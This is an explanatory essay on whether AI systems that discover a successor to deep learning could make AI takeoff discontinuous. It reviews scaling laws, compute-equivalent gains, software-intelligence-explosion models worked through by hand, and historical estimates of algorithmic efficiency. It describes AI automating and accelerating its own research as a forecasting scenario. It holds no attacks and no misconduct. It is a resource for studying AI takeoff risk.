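# AI-discovered successors to deep learning as a source of discontinuous AI takeoff

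## What is a new AI paradigm, and when is a takeoff discontinuous?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Most quantitative models of takeoff treat better algorithms as a smooth multiplier on computing power, with each new improvement letting the same chips do somewhat more. But AI systems that outperform human researchers might find a different way of building AI, and ability might then jump instead of rising smoothly. How seriously to take that possibility depends partly on what counts as a different way of building AI, which could be anything from a new setting in the training program to a replacement for neural networks.

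A paradigm is the basic architecture (network layout), learning method and source of training data that a generation of AI systems shares.

### How developers build today's systems

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning. A deep-learning model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units with an adjustable number, called a weight, on each connection between them. Instead of writing the model's rules by hand, developers give it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that most of the best models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the item being processed. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human-made text. This takes weeks or months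 on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then tune the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The reward may come from human judgments or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the answer. When someone asks the trained model a question, it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more computing power.

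The later stages of training have begun to match or overtake pretraining as the largest consumer of compute, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report also describes a fairly broad consensus that the present design will not reach human-level general intelligence without additions. It identifies long-term memory, learning after release and dependable action in changing environments as missing. Peak ability is high despite these gaps, and the report credits current systems with a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

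### Compute as a yardstick

Forecasters measure training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the safety report covered in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be one order of magnitude, or ten times, larger.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its compute, data and size. For language models the error is the "loss", which falls as the model predicts text better. In its simplest form the curve is

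L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes (text is never fully predictable), and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Compute itself depends on the other two quantities. For a transformer it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of text fragments in the training data.

Because the curve relates compute to performance, it can also be used to measure how much a better algorithm helps. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed, which has a gain of 2. Tom Davidson, a researcher on takeoff, introduced the measure with colleagues in 2023, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

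Suppose a developer needs 10^26 FLOP to train a model to a given error, and a new method needs only 2.5 × 10^25. The efficiency gain is 4, so spending the full 10^26 FLOP on the new method gives a result as good as the old method would have given with 4 × 10^26. That larger number is the effective compute, which the research group Epoch AI defines in a newsletter as the efficiency gain multiplied by the physical training compute.

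A new method's efficiency gain can vary with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), where training with the new method on compute C/f(C) matches training with the old one on compute C. If f is constant, the new method shifts the whole scaling curve sideways. If the new curve is steeper, with an exponent b′ larger than the old b and the same L₀, the improvement is scale-dependent, and f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − b/b′), so the advantage widens as compute increases. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design it replaced to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. These models were very small by current standards, so the widening is less certain for frontier systems.

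Compute-equivalent gain has limits that matter for arguments about sudden jumps. It can come from better data as well as better algorithms, so forecasters often speak of software progress, meaning all progress that does not come from more compute. Epoch AI points out that the measured gain is also large for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model reaches a given level of performance with very little compute, but the technique does not let anyone surpass the large model with the same amount of compute. The measure also fails if a new method can do something that the old one could not do with any amount of compute. The gain would then have no finite value, and a model that represents algorithms as a multiplier could not include it.

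### Four depths of change

Changes to the present design vary widely in depth. The shallowest is a better recipe, which keeps the same kind of network and way of learning but improves the choices within them. A well-known example is the correction of the first scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers in 2020 to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that data should grow as fast as model size, and developers got more out of the same compute budget without changing the transformer.

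A new architecture changes the layout of the network. The LSTM carries a running memory as it processes a text, whereas the transformer processes the whole passage at once. The field moved from one to the other around 2017 but kept the basic method of training by prediction. The transformer's attention mechanism compares every item with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba, a newer kind of layer, keeps a compressed running state, so its computation grows only in proportion to length. Developers have already used it in large models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an open model family that mixes Mamba layers with transformer layers.

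A new learning method changes how a model turns experience into ability, and it does not require giving up the transformer. Current models learn first from human text and then from rewards, after which their weights stay frozen. A successor might learn by reinforcement from the start or keep learning while in use. It might also adjust its weights by some rule other than gradient descent, the error-reducing procedure used to train all of today's large models.

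The deepest change would be to a system that is not a trained neural network. Examples include the hand-written, rule-based AI of earlier decades and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data seen so far and gives simpler programs more weight. Genewein and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient learner on average over all computable sequences. No computer can run it exactly, but it shows that an ideal learner can be defined precisely without reference to layers or weights.

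Genewein and colleagues draw the line differently. They call a change an "evolution" of the paradigm if a large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models, and they include continual learning, near-unlimited memory and Mamba-like designs in this group. "Paradigm shifts" are more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures, which they consider close to impossible to forecast. Their distinction depends on how familiar a change is as well as how deep it is. A Mamba hybrid has a new architecture and still counts as an evolution, as would a model that learned continually, despite its new learning method. World models, internal simulations that a system can use to plan, appear in both categories. The distinction is useful for forecasting because familiar ideas have a track record, but it gives little idea of how large a gain to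 expect, since a much-studied change can bring a large gain and a completely novel design can perform worse than what it replaces.

Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges the discoveries behind today's language models as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a basic layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. Alexander then asks how far back one must go to find an ancestor that a future general intelligence shares with today's models. He uses the tree to estimate how soon a shift might come, and expects the common ancestor to be fairly recent. He argues that neural networks can be generally intelligent because the brain is one, and that deep learning is a reasonable way to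 get the brain's kind of learning onto computers. The first half of that argument is stronger than the second, because the brain shows that some network of neurons suffices but not that gradient descent on text is a good substitute for whatever learning rule the brain uses.

Two well-known critics of language models disagree about how much AI needs to change. As Alexander describes them, Yann LeCun thinks that the first general intelligences may still use deep learning but not language models, whereas Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Both might say that AI needs to go "beyond" what it has now, but they would mean different degrees of change. Public debate is vague in the same way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that catastrophe is not imminent because general intelligence "may require major new breakthroughs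 beyond current deep learning". That phrase could describe either a new architecture or a replacement for neural networks. The argument works only if the missing breakthrough is far away, and a new architecture may not be.

### Fast and discontinuous takeoffs

The classic definition of takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from general intelligence to superintelligence. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, traces this definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and calls the terms "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists eight definitions of general intelligence, ranging from matching a typical worker in most professions to matching the best experts at virtually everything. The same takeoff will look longer if it is measured from the lower bar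 than from the higher one.

Paul Christiano, a leading defender of gradual takeoff, measures takeoff by economic output instead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This became the standard meaning of "slow takeoff", although an economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year.

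Speed and continuity are separate properties of a takeoff. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* explains that progress can be fast and smooth if it accelerates along a predictable curve, or slow and discontinuous if long quiet stretches separate a few surprising jumps. Davidson's forecast is fast and smooth. As reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, it gives about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no gaps. A smooth takeoff may even finish sooner than a discontinuous one, because AI resources are already helping to produce more AI resources, as the LessWrong post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* points out.

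AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above the level that past progress would predict. It gives the size of a discontinuity as the number of years the old rate would have needed to produce the same improvement. In computer chess, for example, the record rating in 2007 was a bit over five years ahead of trend. Applying the definition takes judgment about how to extend the old trend and which measure to use. The paper excludes measures that start from zero, since the first scooter of any brand is an infinite increase in the number of such scooters. A badly chosen test can also show a jump when the underlying ability grew smoothly, and Genewein and colleagues warn that this may explain some apparent leaps in language models.

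Under this definition, the faster the existing trend, the larger an algorithmic breakthrough has to be to count as a discontinuity. Suppose a new method gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000 and can be used immediately. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3× a year, so the method would equal a little over six years of algorithmic progress. They estimate that effective compute as a whole grows about 10× a year (1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from more spending and 3× from algorithms, multiplied and rounded down), so the method would equal three years of that growth. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10× a year for software alone, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The method would equal ten years of software progress at the low end of that interval and less than two at the high end.

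### Discoveries by people and by AI

People found the transformer, and they might find its successor before any AI could. That discovery might itself produce the first human-level systems, and takeoff would then begin with a jump. If AI instead finds the successor after surpassing human researchers, takeoff will already be under way, and the jump will come when AI labor has probably already sped up progress.

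AI could also speed up its own development without any new paradigm. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate while compute stays fixed, and a long run of better training recipes and data might be enough to sustain one. Genewein and colleagues separate three routes by which AI could improve AI: through code and designs, through useful data, and through the organization of many agents working together. Only the route through designs leads to a successor to deep learning. AI Impacts notes that the feedback loop would "not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though a fast enough loop would look much like one from the outside.

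Human and machine discovery are already becoming harder to separate. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Such help can mean writing code or running experiments that people designed, which is much less than proposing a new learning method and recognizing that it works.

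## How do takeoff models represent better algorithms, and what do they leave out?

Takeoff models differ mainly in what makes their multiplier on physical compute grow. One of the simplest is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), where Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how fast AI would improve once it could do all the work of AI researchers. Four inputs determine the result, so a reader can work through a run by hand and see where a new paradigm would have to fit.

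### The equations

The simulation starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Physical compute stays constant from then on, so all further progress comes from software.

The variable S stands for the level of software. It doubles when developers find an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden convert a smarter model's extra ability into an equivalent number of extra copies. They count each doubling of training efficiency as 2 doublings of copies, which is a rough estimate. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

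The law of motion for software gives the speed at which S rises:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

Here R is research input and a is a constant. The exponent λ captures duplicated effort among researchers working in parallel. At its median value of 0.6, doubling R makes progress only about 50% faster. The exponent β, with a median of 0.25, captures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same form, which it takes from a 1995 model of idea production by the economist Charles Jones.

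Research input combines L, the cognitive labor of the AI researchers, with C, the compute available for experiments:

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

The constants b and c set the units. With α at 0.5, research input grows with the square root of labor. The simulation holds C constant. In the equation, more labor can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, no matter how severe.

The loop closes because L is proportional to S: better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Combining the three relations, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). If λα is larger than β, the extra labor from each doubling of software outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one, and progress accelerates. The returns to software R&D express the same comparison as a ratio, r = λα/β. At the median values r is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2, so a doubling of cumulative research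 effort doubles software 1.2 times. Writing p for λα, the rule for each successive doubling is

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, so without a limit the equation would take software to infinity in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by capping software at its effective limits, which they estimate, mainly by comparison with human learning, to be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated research system. Every time software doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the cap.

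### The median case by hand

Software in these units has recently doubled about every three months. Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much faster it would double once AI does all the research. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed by 30^0.3, or 2.8, after allowing for duplicated effort. If they also think 30 times as fast, which involves no duplication, that multiplies the speed by another 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, these changes amount to 900 times as much labor and make software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

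The first doubling therefore takes 3/8 of a month, or 11.4 days. The second takes 0.966 times as long, or 11.0 days, because the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05 and 2^(−0.05) is 0.966. The median ceiling is 11 OOMs away, which is about 37 doublings of training efficiency, or about 73 doublings of software at the exchange rate of 2, so each doubling of software lowers r by 1.2/73, or about 0.016.

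| Doubling | Days it takes | Days since the start | Level of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 11 | 2× |
| 2 | 11.0 | 22 | 4× |
| 3 | 10.7 | 33 | 8× |
| 4 | 10.4 | 43 | 16× |

At the old rate, these four doublings would have taken a year. Most of the difference comes from the eightfold speed-up at the start, since the feedback loop has shortened the doubling time by only 9%. The loop also weakens quickly. In the median case, r reaches 1 and acceleration stops after roughly 12 doublings, one-sixth of the way to the ceiling. By then a doubling takes about nine days, and every later one takes longer. By the end of the first year, the calculation gives a little over 30 doublings, or about eight years of software progress at the old rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so this equals about four years of AI progress overall.

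### Results and the evidence behind r

There is a wide range around the median values. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random: an initial speed-up between 2 and 32, r between 0.4 and 3.6, p between 0.15 and 0.6, and a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in about 60% of runs, and into four months in about 40%. At least ten years fit into one year in about 20% of runs.

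The range for r matters a great deal, but little evidence supports it. Davidson and Houlden began with data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They multiplied this by 2 because better training also brings more capable models, and raised it again to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. Then they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because past researchers may have found easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for software being closer to its limits by about 2030. These judgments change the estimate by much more than 0.4, the gap between the original measurement and 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown.

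Other evidence leans the same way. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth concluded that software in several areas of machine learning and computer science was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing. But the number of researchers is a crude measure of research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes continuing disagreement among experts to flawed data and to reliance on the Jones model itself.

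Even in the fastest runs, the level of software does not jump, although its growth rate rises eightfold on the first day in the median case. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, the growth rate does not jump either. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32% in that variant, which Davidson and Houlden attribute to the higher r and more distant ceiling they gave it.

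The ceiling also limits each run to at most 16 years of progress, so no run can fit 30 years of progress into one. Davidson and Houlden write that progress will not be 30 times faster over a year "absent a major paradigm shift". The alternative, 30 OOMs of further efficiency gains, seems less likely to them. They note that their equations leave out the possibilities that superhuman AI might find a radically new kind of progress, or that the current paradigm might stop yielding gains soon after AI takes over research. They therefore expect to "underestimate the size of the tails in both directions".

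### New methods in three other models

Davidson's earlier model, published in 2023 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, covers the years before full automation and includes hardware and spending as well as software. It tracks the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to build human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and gives 10^36 FLOP as a best guess. In the model, later ideas only reduce the amount needed. AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks needs about 10^32 FLOP on the same scale, so takeoff spans about 4 OOMs. Human investment alone would add about half an OOM a year, so takeoff would last eight years. AI's help with research shortens this to about five, and accounting for uncertainty in the inputs gives Davidson's median forecast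 of roughly three.

In this framework, developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling the current paradigm, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". Davidson accounts for this omission outside the model by assigning a probability of about 6% to a jump of more than ten years of progress around the human range. That possibility is the main reason Davidson adds about 10% to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. Davidson's strongest case for a slow takeoff also includes the need for new paradigms, as a bottleneck that the model omits. A new paradigm could therefore delay takeoff if human-level AI requires one, or make takeoff very short if it arrives when AI is already close to human level.

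The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives more attention to how AI would choose its research. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", and finally improves itself without human help. Research taste is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. An AI with better taste gets more from each experiment, which could let progress accelerate even without more compute or faster coding. In the median case, taste improves too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

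In the model, taste only raises the value of each experiment, so an AI with superb taste makes the same kind of progress more quickly. This doesn't capture the discovery of a new paradigm, even though finding one is largely a matter of backing the right idea. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, describes a less smooth future in the commentary published with the model. He thinks the most plausible limitations of the current paradigm are in learning on the job and learning from little data, and that AI might automate research without overcoming them. He expects paradigm shifts to start soon after automation greatly speeds up research. The commentary also raises the possibility of modeling new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend in AI's abilities changes slope. That would include the shifts in the forecast, but as changes in slope rather than jumps in level.

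In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project revised the model. It now simulates the leading developer's training runs explicitly, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. It can also estimate when automated coding will arrive from three different trends: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives human programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three gave similar dates, which is some reassurance about the coding forecast but does not test the assumption that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. The group converts effective compute into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, by adding a fixed number of points for each OOM. In the model, a new learning method can therefore raise the score only by adding effective compute, not by changing how many points each OOM is worth. The forecasters call the idea that one number for training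 compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, widened the model to the whole economy. In their version, two feedback loops can overcome the diminishing returns to ideas: advances in one research sector help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that runs to infinity in finite time. This result comes from more research effort, while the kind of ideas that research finds stays the same. Economists have yet to model much of how researchers choose ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) lists research taste and vision among the subjects for future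 work.

### Four ways to add a paradigm shift

All these models could represent a new paradigm, most simply as a one-off jump that multiplies effective compute by a factor G on the day a developer starts using the new method. If effective compute has been growing by a factor g each year, the jump equals log G / log g years of growth, so a 1,000-fold gain equals three years of growth at 10× a year. In Davidson's 2023 model, the same gain would cover 3 of the 4 orders of magnitude between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do them all. If human investment adds half an order of magnitude a year, that is six years of progress.

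During a software intelligence explosion, the jump would put progress only about half a year ahead of the AI-driven trend, compared with three years ahead of the human-driven one. A 1,000-fold gain in training efficiency is ten doublings, or about 20 doublings of software in the Davidson–Houlden model, and the median run gets that far in a little over six months without a new paradigm. The jump would also use up 3 of the 11 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. That would lower r from 1.2 to about 0.87, so progress would then start to slow, though a doubling would still take only about ten days at first.

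A new paradigm could instead have a steeper scaling curve. The models assume that each doubling of effective compute will improve AI as much as it has in the past, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that architectures with better scaling would make their forecast too cautious. If a new method raised the exponent b of the scaling law by 25%, using ten times more compute with it would be equivalent to using about 18 times more (10^1.25) with the old method. With physical compute held fixed, the new method would first produce a jump whose size depends on the scale at which developers use it. Each later efficiency gain would then improve AI more than before.

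A new paradigm might raise the returns to research (r), since a new field may have many easy improvements that nobody has looked for. If r rose from 1.2 to 2.4 at the start of the median run, the first doubling would still take 11.4 days, but the next two would take about 10.1 and 9.0 days instead of 11.0 and 10.7. There would be no jump, and an observer might need several doublings to notice the change. A new paradigm could also have a lower r if testing its ideas took much larger experiments than testing improvements to the transformer.

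The last way is to move the ceiling further away. This would make almost no difference in the first weeks, because the ceiling affects only how quickly r declines. Over the whole takeoff, a more distant ceiling has a much larger effect when r starts high. At the median r of 1.2, progress accelerates for one-sixth of the distance to the ceiling, so moving the ceiling from 11 to 16 OOMs extends the acceleration from about 1.8 OOMs to 2.7. If r also starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for seven-twelfths of the distance, which is more than 9 OOMs with the ceiling at 16.

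The effective limits of software apply to every possible algorithm, so no discovery can move them. A new paradigm could only show that forecasters had put them too close. But a particular paradigm can have its own limits, well below the effective ones. Davidson and Houlden assume that returns (r) fall steadily with each doubling, but say that returns might really collapse far from the effective limits or hold up until software has almost reached them. If deep learning runs out of improvements early, software progress could stall until researchers find a successor and then resume with a jump. No choice of inputs to their model produces that path.

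## How much efficiency did past breakthroughs in deep learning bring?

Takeoff models treat software progress as smooth partly because historical estimates seem to show that it has been. But the most cited estimate came from fitting a curve that was already assumed to be smooth. Newer experiments suggest that the move from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for most of the measurable gain in language model training efficiency since 2012. The transformer's advantage grew as developers used more compute, so a single discovery could look like years of steady progress.

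### Early estimates from images and text

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute, in FLOP, it took to train later designs to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the best design in 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip density, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

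The 44-fold gain came in fairly small steps. In 2014 a design called GoogLeNet cut the compute 4.3-fold, and four later designs brought the total to 11, 21, 25 and 44. Even GoogLeNet was less than a year ahead of the trend of compute halving every 16 months. Progress in machine translation was more abrupt. The transformer needed one-ninth of the compute of the Google system that had led the field a year earlier, a gain that would have taken more than four years at the image-recognition rate.

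These figures depend on the accuracy target researchers choose. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the measured gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%.

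The standard estimate for language comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for which Anson Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They started with a scaling law that gives a model's loss from its size N and its training data D, and added the passage of time:

L = A / (N · e^(nt))^α + B / (D · e^(dt))^β

Here t is the year, n and d are the rates at which better algorithms increase effective model size and effective data, and the other letters are fitted constants. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the well-known 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

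Because n and d are constants, the equation produces a smooth exponential even if real progress was uneven. Ho and colleagues tested for a break by letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. When they placed the break at the start of 2017, the year of the transformer, progress was much faster after it than before. Placing it in other years made little difference. They did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, but they had too little data to rule one out. They separately estimated that the transformer gave a 7.2-fold efficiency gain (interval 3.3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

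Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. The equation treats all developers as having the same algorithms in a given year, but developers decide how much data to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. If those with better methods use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. The fitted exponent on data is about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. At face value, this means the estimate overstates the rate of progress ninefold, and the required compute halves every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. The bias could run in the opposite direction if the companies with the most data have the best algorithms. In Whitfill's simulations,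 true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which pattern held.

### One large gain and many small ones

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the compute and the algorithm themselves. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million weights and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. The largest efficiency gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's signals in a stable range. A better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold.

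These gains overlap. Multiplying the individual results together predicts that a modern transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest loss, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes that developers made to the transformer after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing one part of a well-tuned system exaggerates that part's contribution, so forecasters who multiply published gains together will overestimate the total.

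Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and a design called mixture-of-experts, none of which they had tested themselves. The total was about 76-fold at small scale, almost 300 times less than 22,000.

To test whether the missing gain appears at larger scale, they trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to about 29 million weights. Loss above the unavoidable minimum fell as C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Because the slopes differ, the transformer's advantage widened within the experiments, and extending both curves to the compute of 2017 makes it about 77-fold. Reversing the four later changes barely affected the slope. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain equals about three years of that growth.

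The gain from correcting the first scaling laws also depends on scale. This correction is often called the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, after the lead researcher of the 2020 paper that proposed the first laws and the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022. The 2020 advice was nearly right for the model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but it became more wasteful as training runs grew. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following it would take 1.2 times as much compute as needed at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 times as much at 10^24 FLOP.

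Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate efficiency gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale they get a 352-fold gain from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. The product is about 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than the older estimate. Because the gains multiply, their shares are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla correction for 16%.

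Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth trends suggest. But the field, though growing fast, made only one architectural change of this size from 2012 to 2023, so any estimate of how often such changes happen is very uncertain.

### Extrapolating a gain that grows with scale

Posts about this work often quote an earlier version of the paper, with larger numbers. In Epoch AI's summary, for example, the transformer is 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the gain is proportional to C^k, these two points give

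k = log(26 / 6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. There are eight tenfold increases between 10^15 and 10^23 FLOP, the scale of notable models around 2025. The advantage there would be about 14,000-fold, and Epoch AI's own extrapolation gives a total gain of over 20,000.

In the latest version of the paper, the exponents imply that k is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, and the fitted curves give the transformer an advantage of about 650-fold at 10^23 FLOP. This extrapolated gain is about a twentieth of the earlier version's, but the transformer's advantage grows with scale in both versions.

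The extrapolation is fragile because the LSTM runs in the earlier version used less than 10^17 FLOP, a million times less than 10^23. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, their total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The total may also double count some of the gain. The fitted curves, which put the modern transformer about 365 times ahead at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, already assume a good balance between data and model size, but the total multiplies a similar figure by another 3.7 for that balance.

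When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, one discovery can also produce a steady trend. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines developers who adopt the transformer in 2018 and never improve it again. If its lead over the LSTM grows tenfold as they scale it up between 2018 and 2025, the usual statistical method will show a tenfold algorithmic improvement. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows 63% a year relative to the LSTM as compute increases but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

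A future successor to the transformer could therefore perform no better than existing methods in a small experiment, or even worse, and pull ahead only in large training runs. The field would benefit gradually if developers scaled it up over several years, and suddenly if they first used it at the frontier. Scale dependence also means that software might have improved much more slowly if compute had stayed fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using figures from the earlier version of the paper, gives a gain of 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the historical growth in compute, and 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

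Mixture-of-experts may be another method whose gain grows with scale. In this design, the network contains many sub-networks and sends each fragment of text to only a few of them, so a model can have more weights without using more compute on each fragment. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts with a constant 2-fold gain, based on earlier papers. Forethought points to two scaling studies with larger estimates, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The higher figure comes from the smaller scale, so the studies disagree, but in both the gain rises with compute.

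DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, combined several such refinements. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, it used a better mixture-of-experts design, more efficient attention and a method for predicting several tokens at once. It was the best open model of its time and used a tenth as much compute as the runner-up, Llama 3. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from the three techniques and how much from differences in training data.

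### How much of the progress came from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering text that resembles benchmark tasks. Millidge offered this as a judgment from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute.

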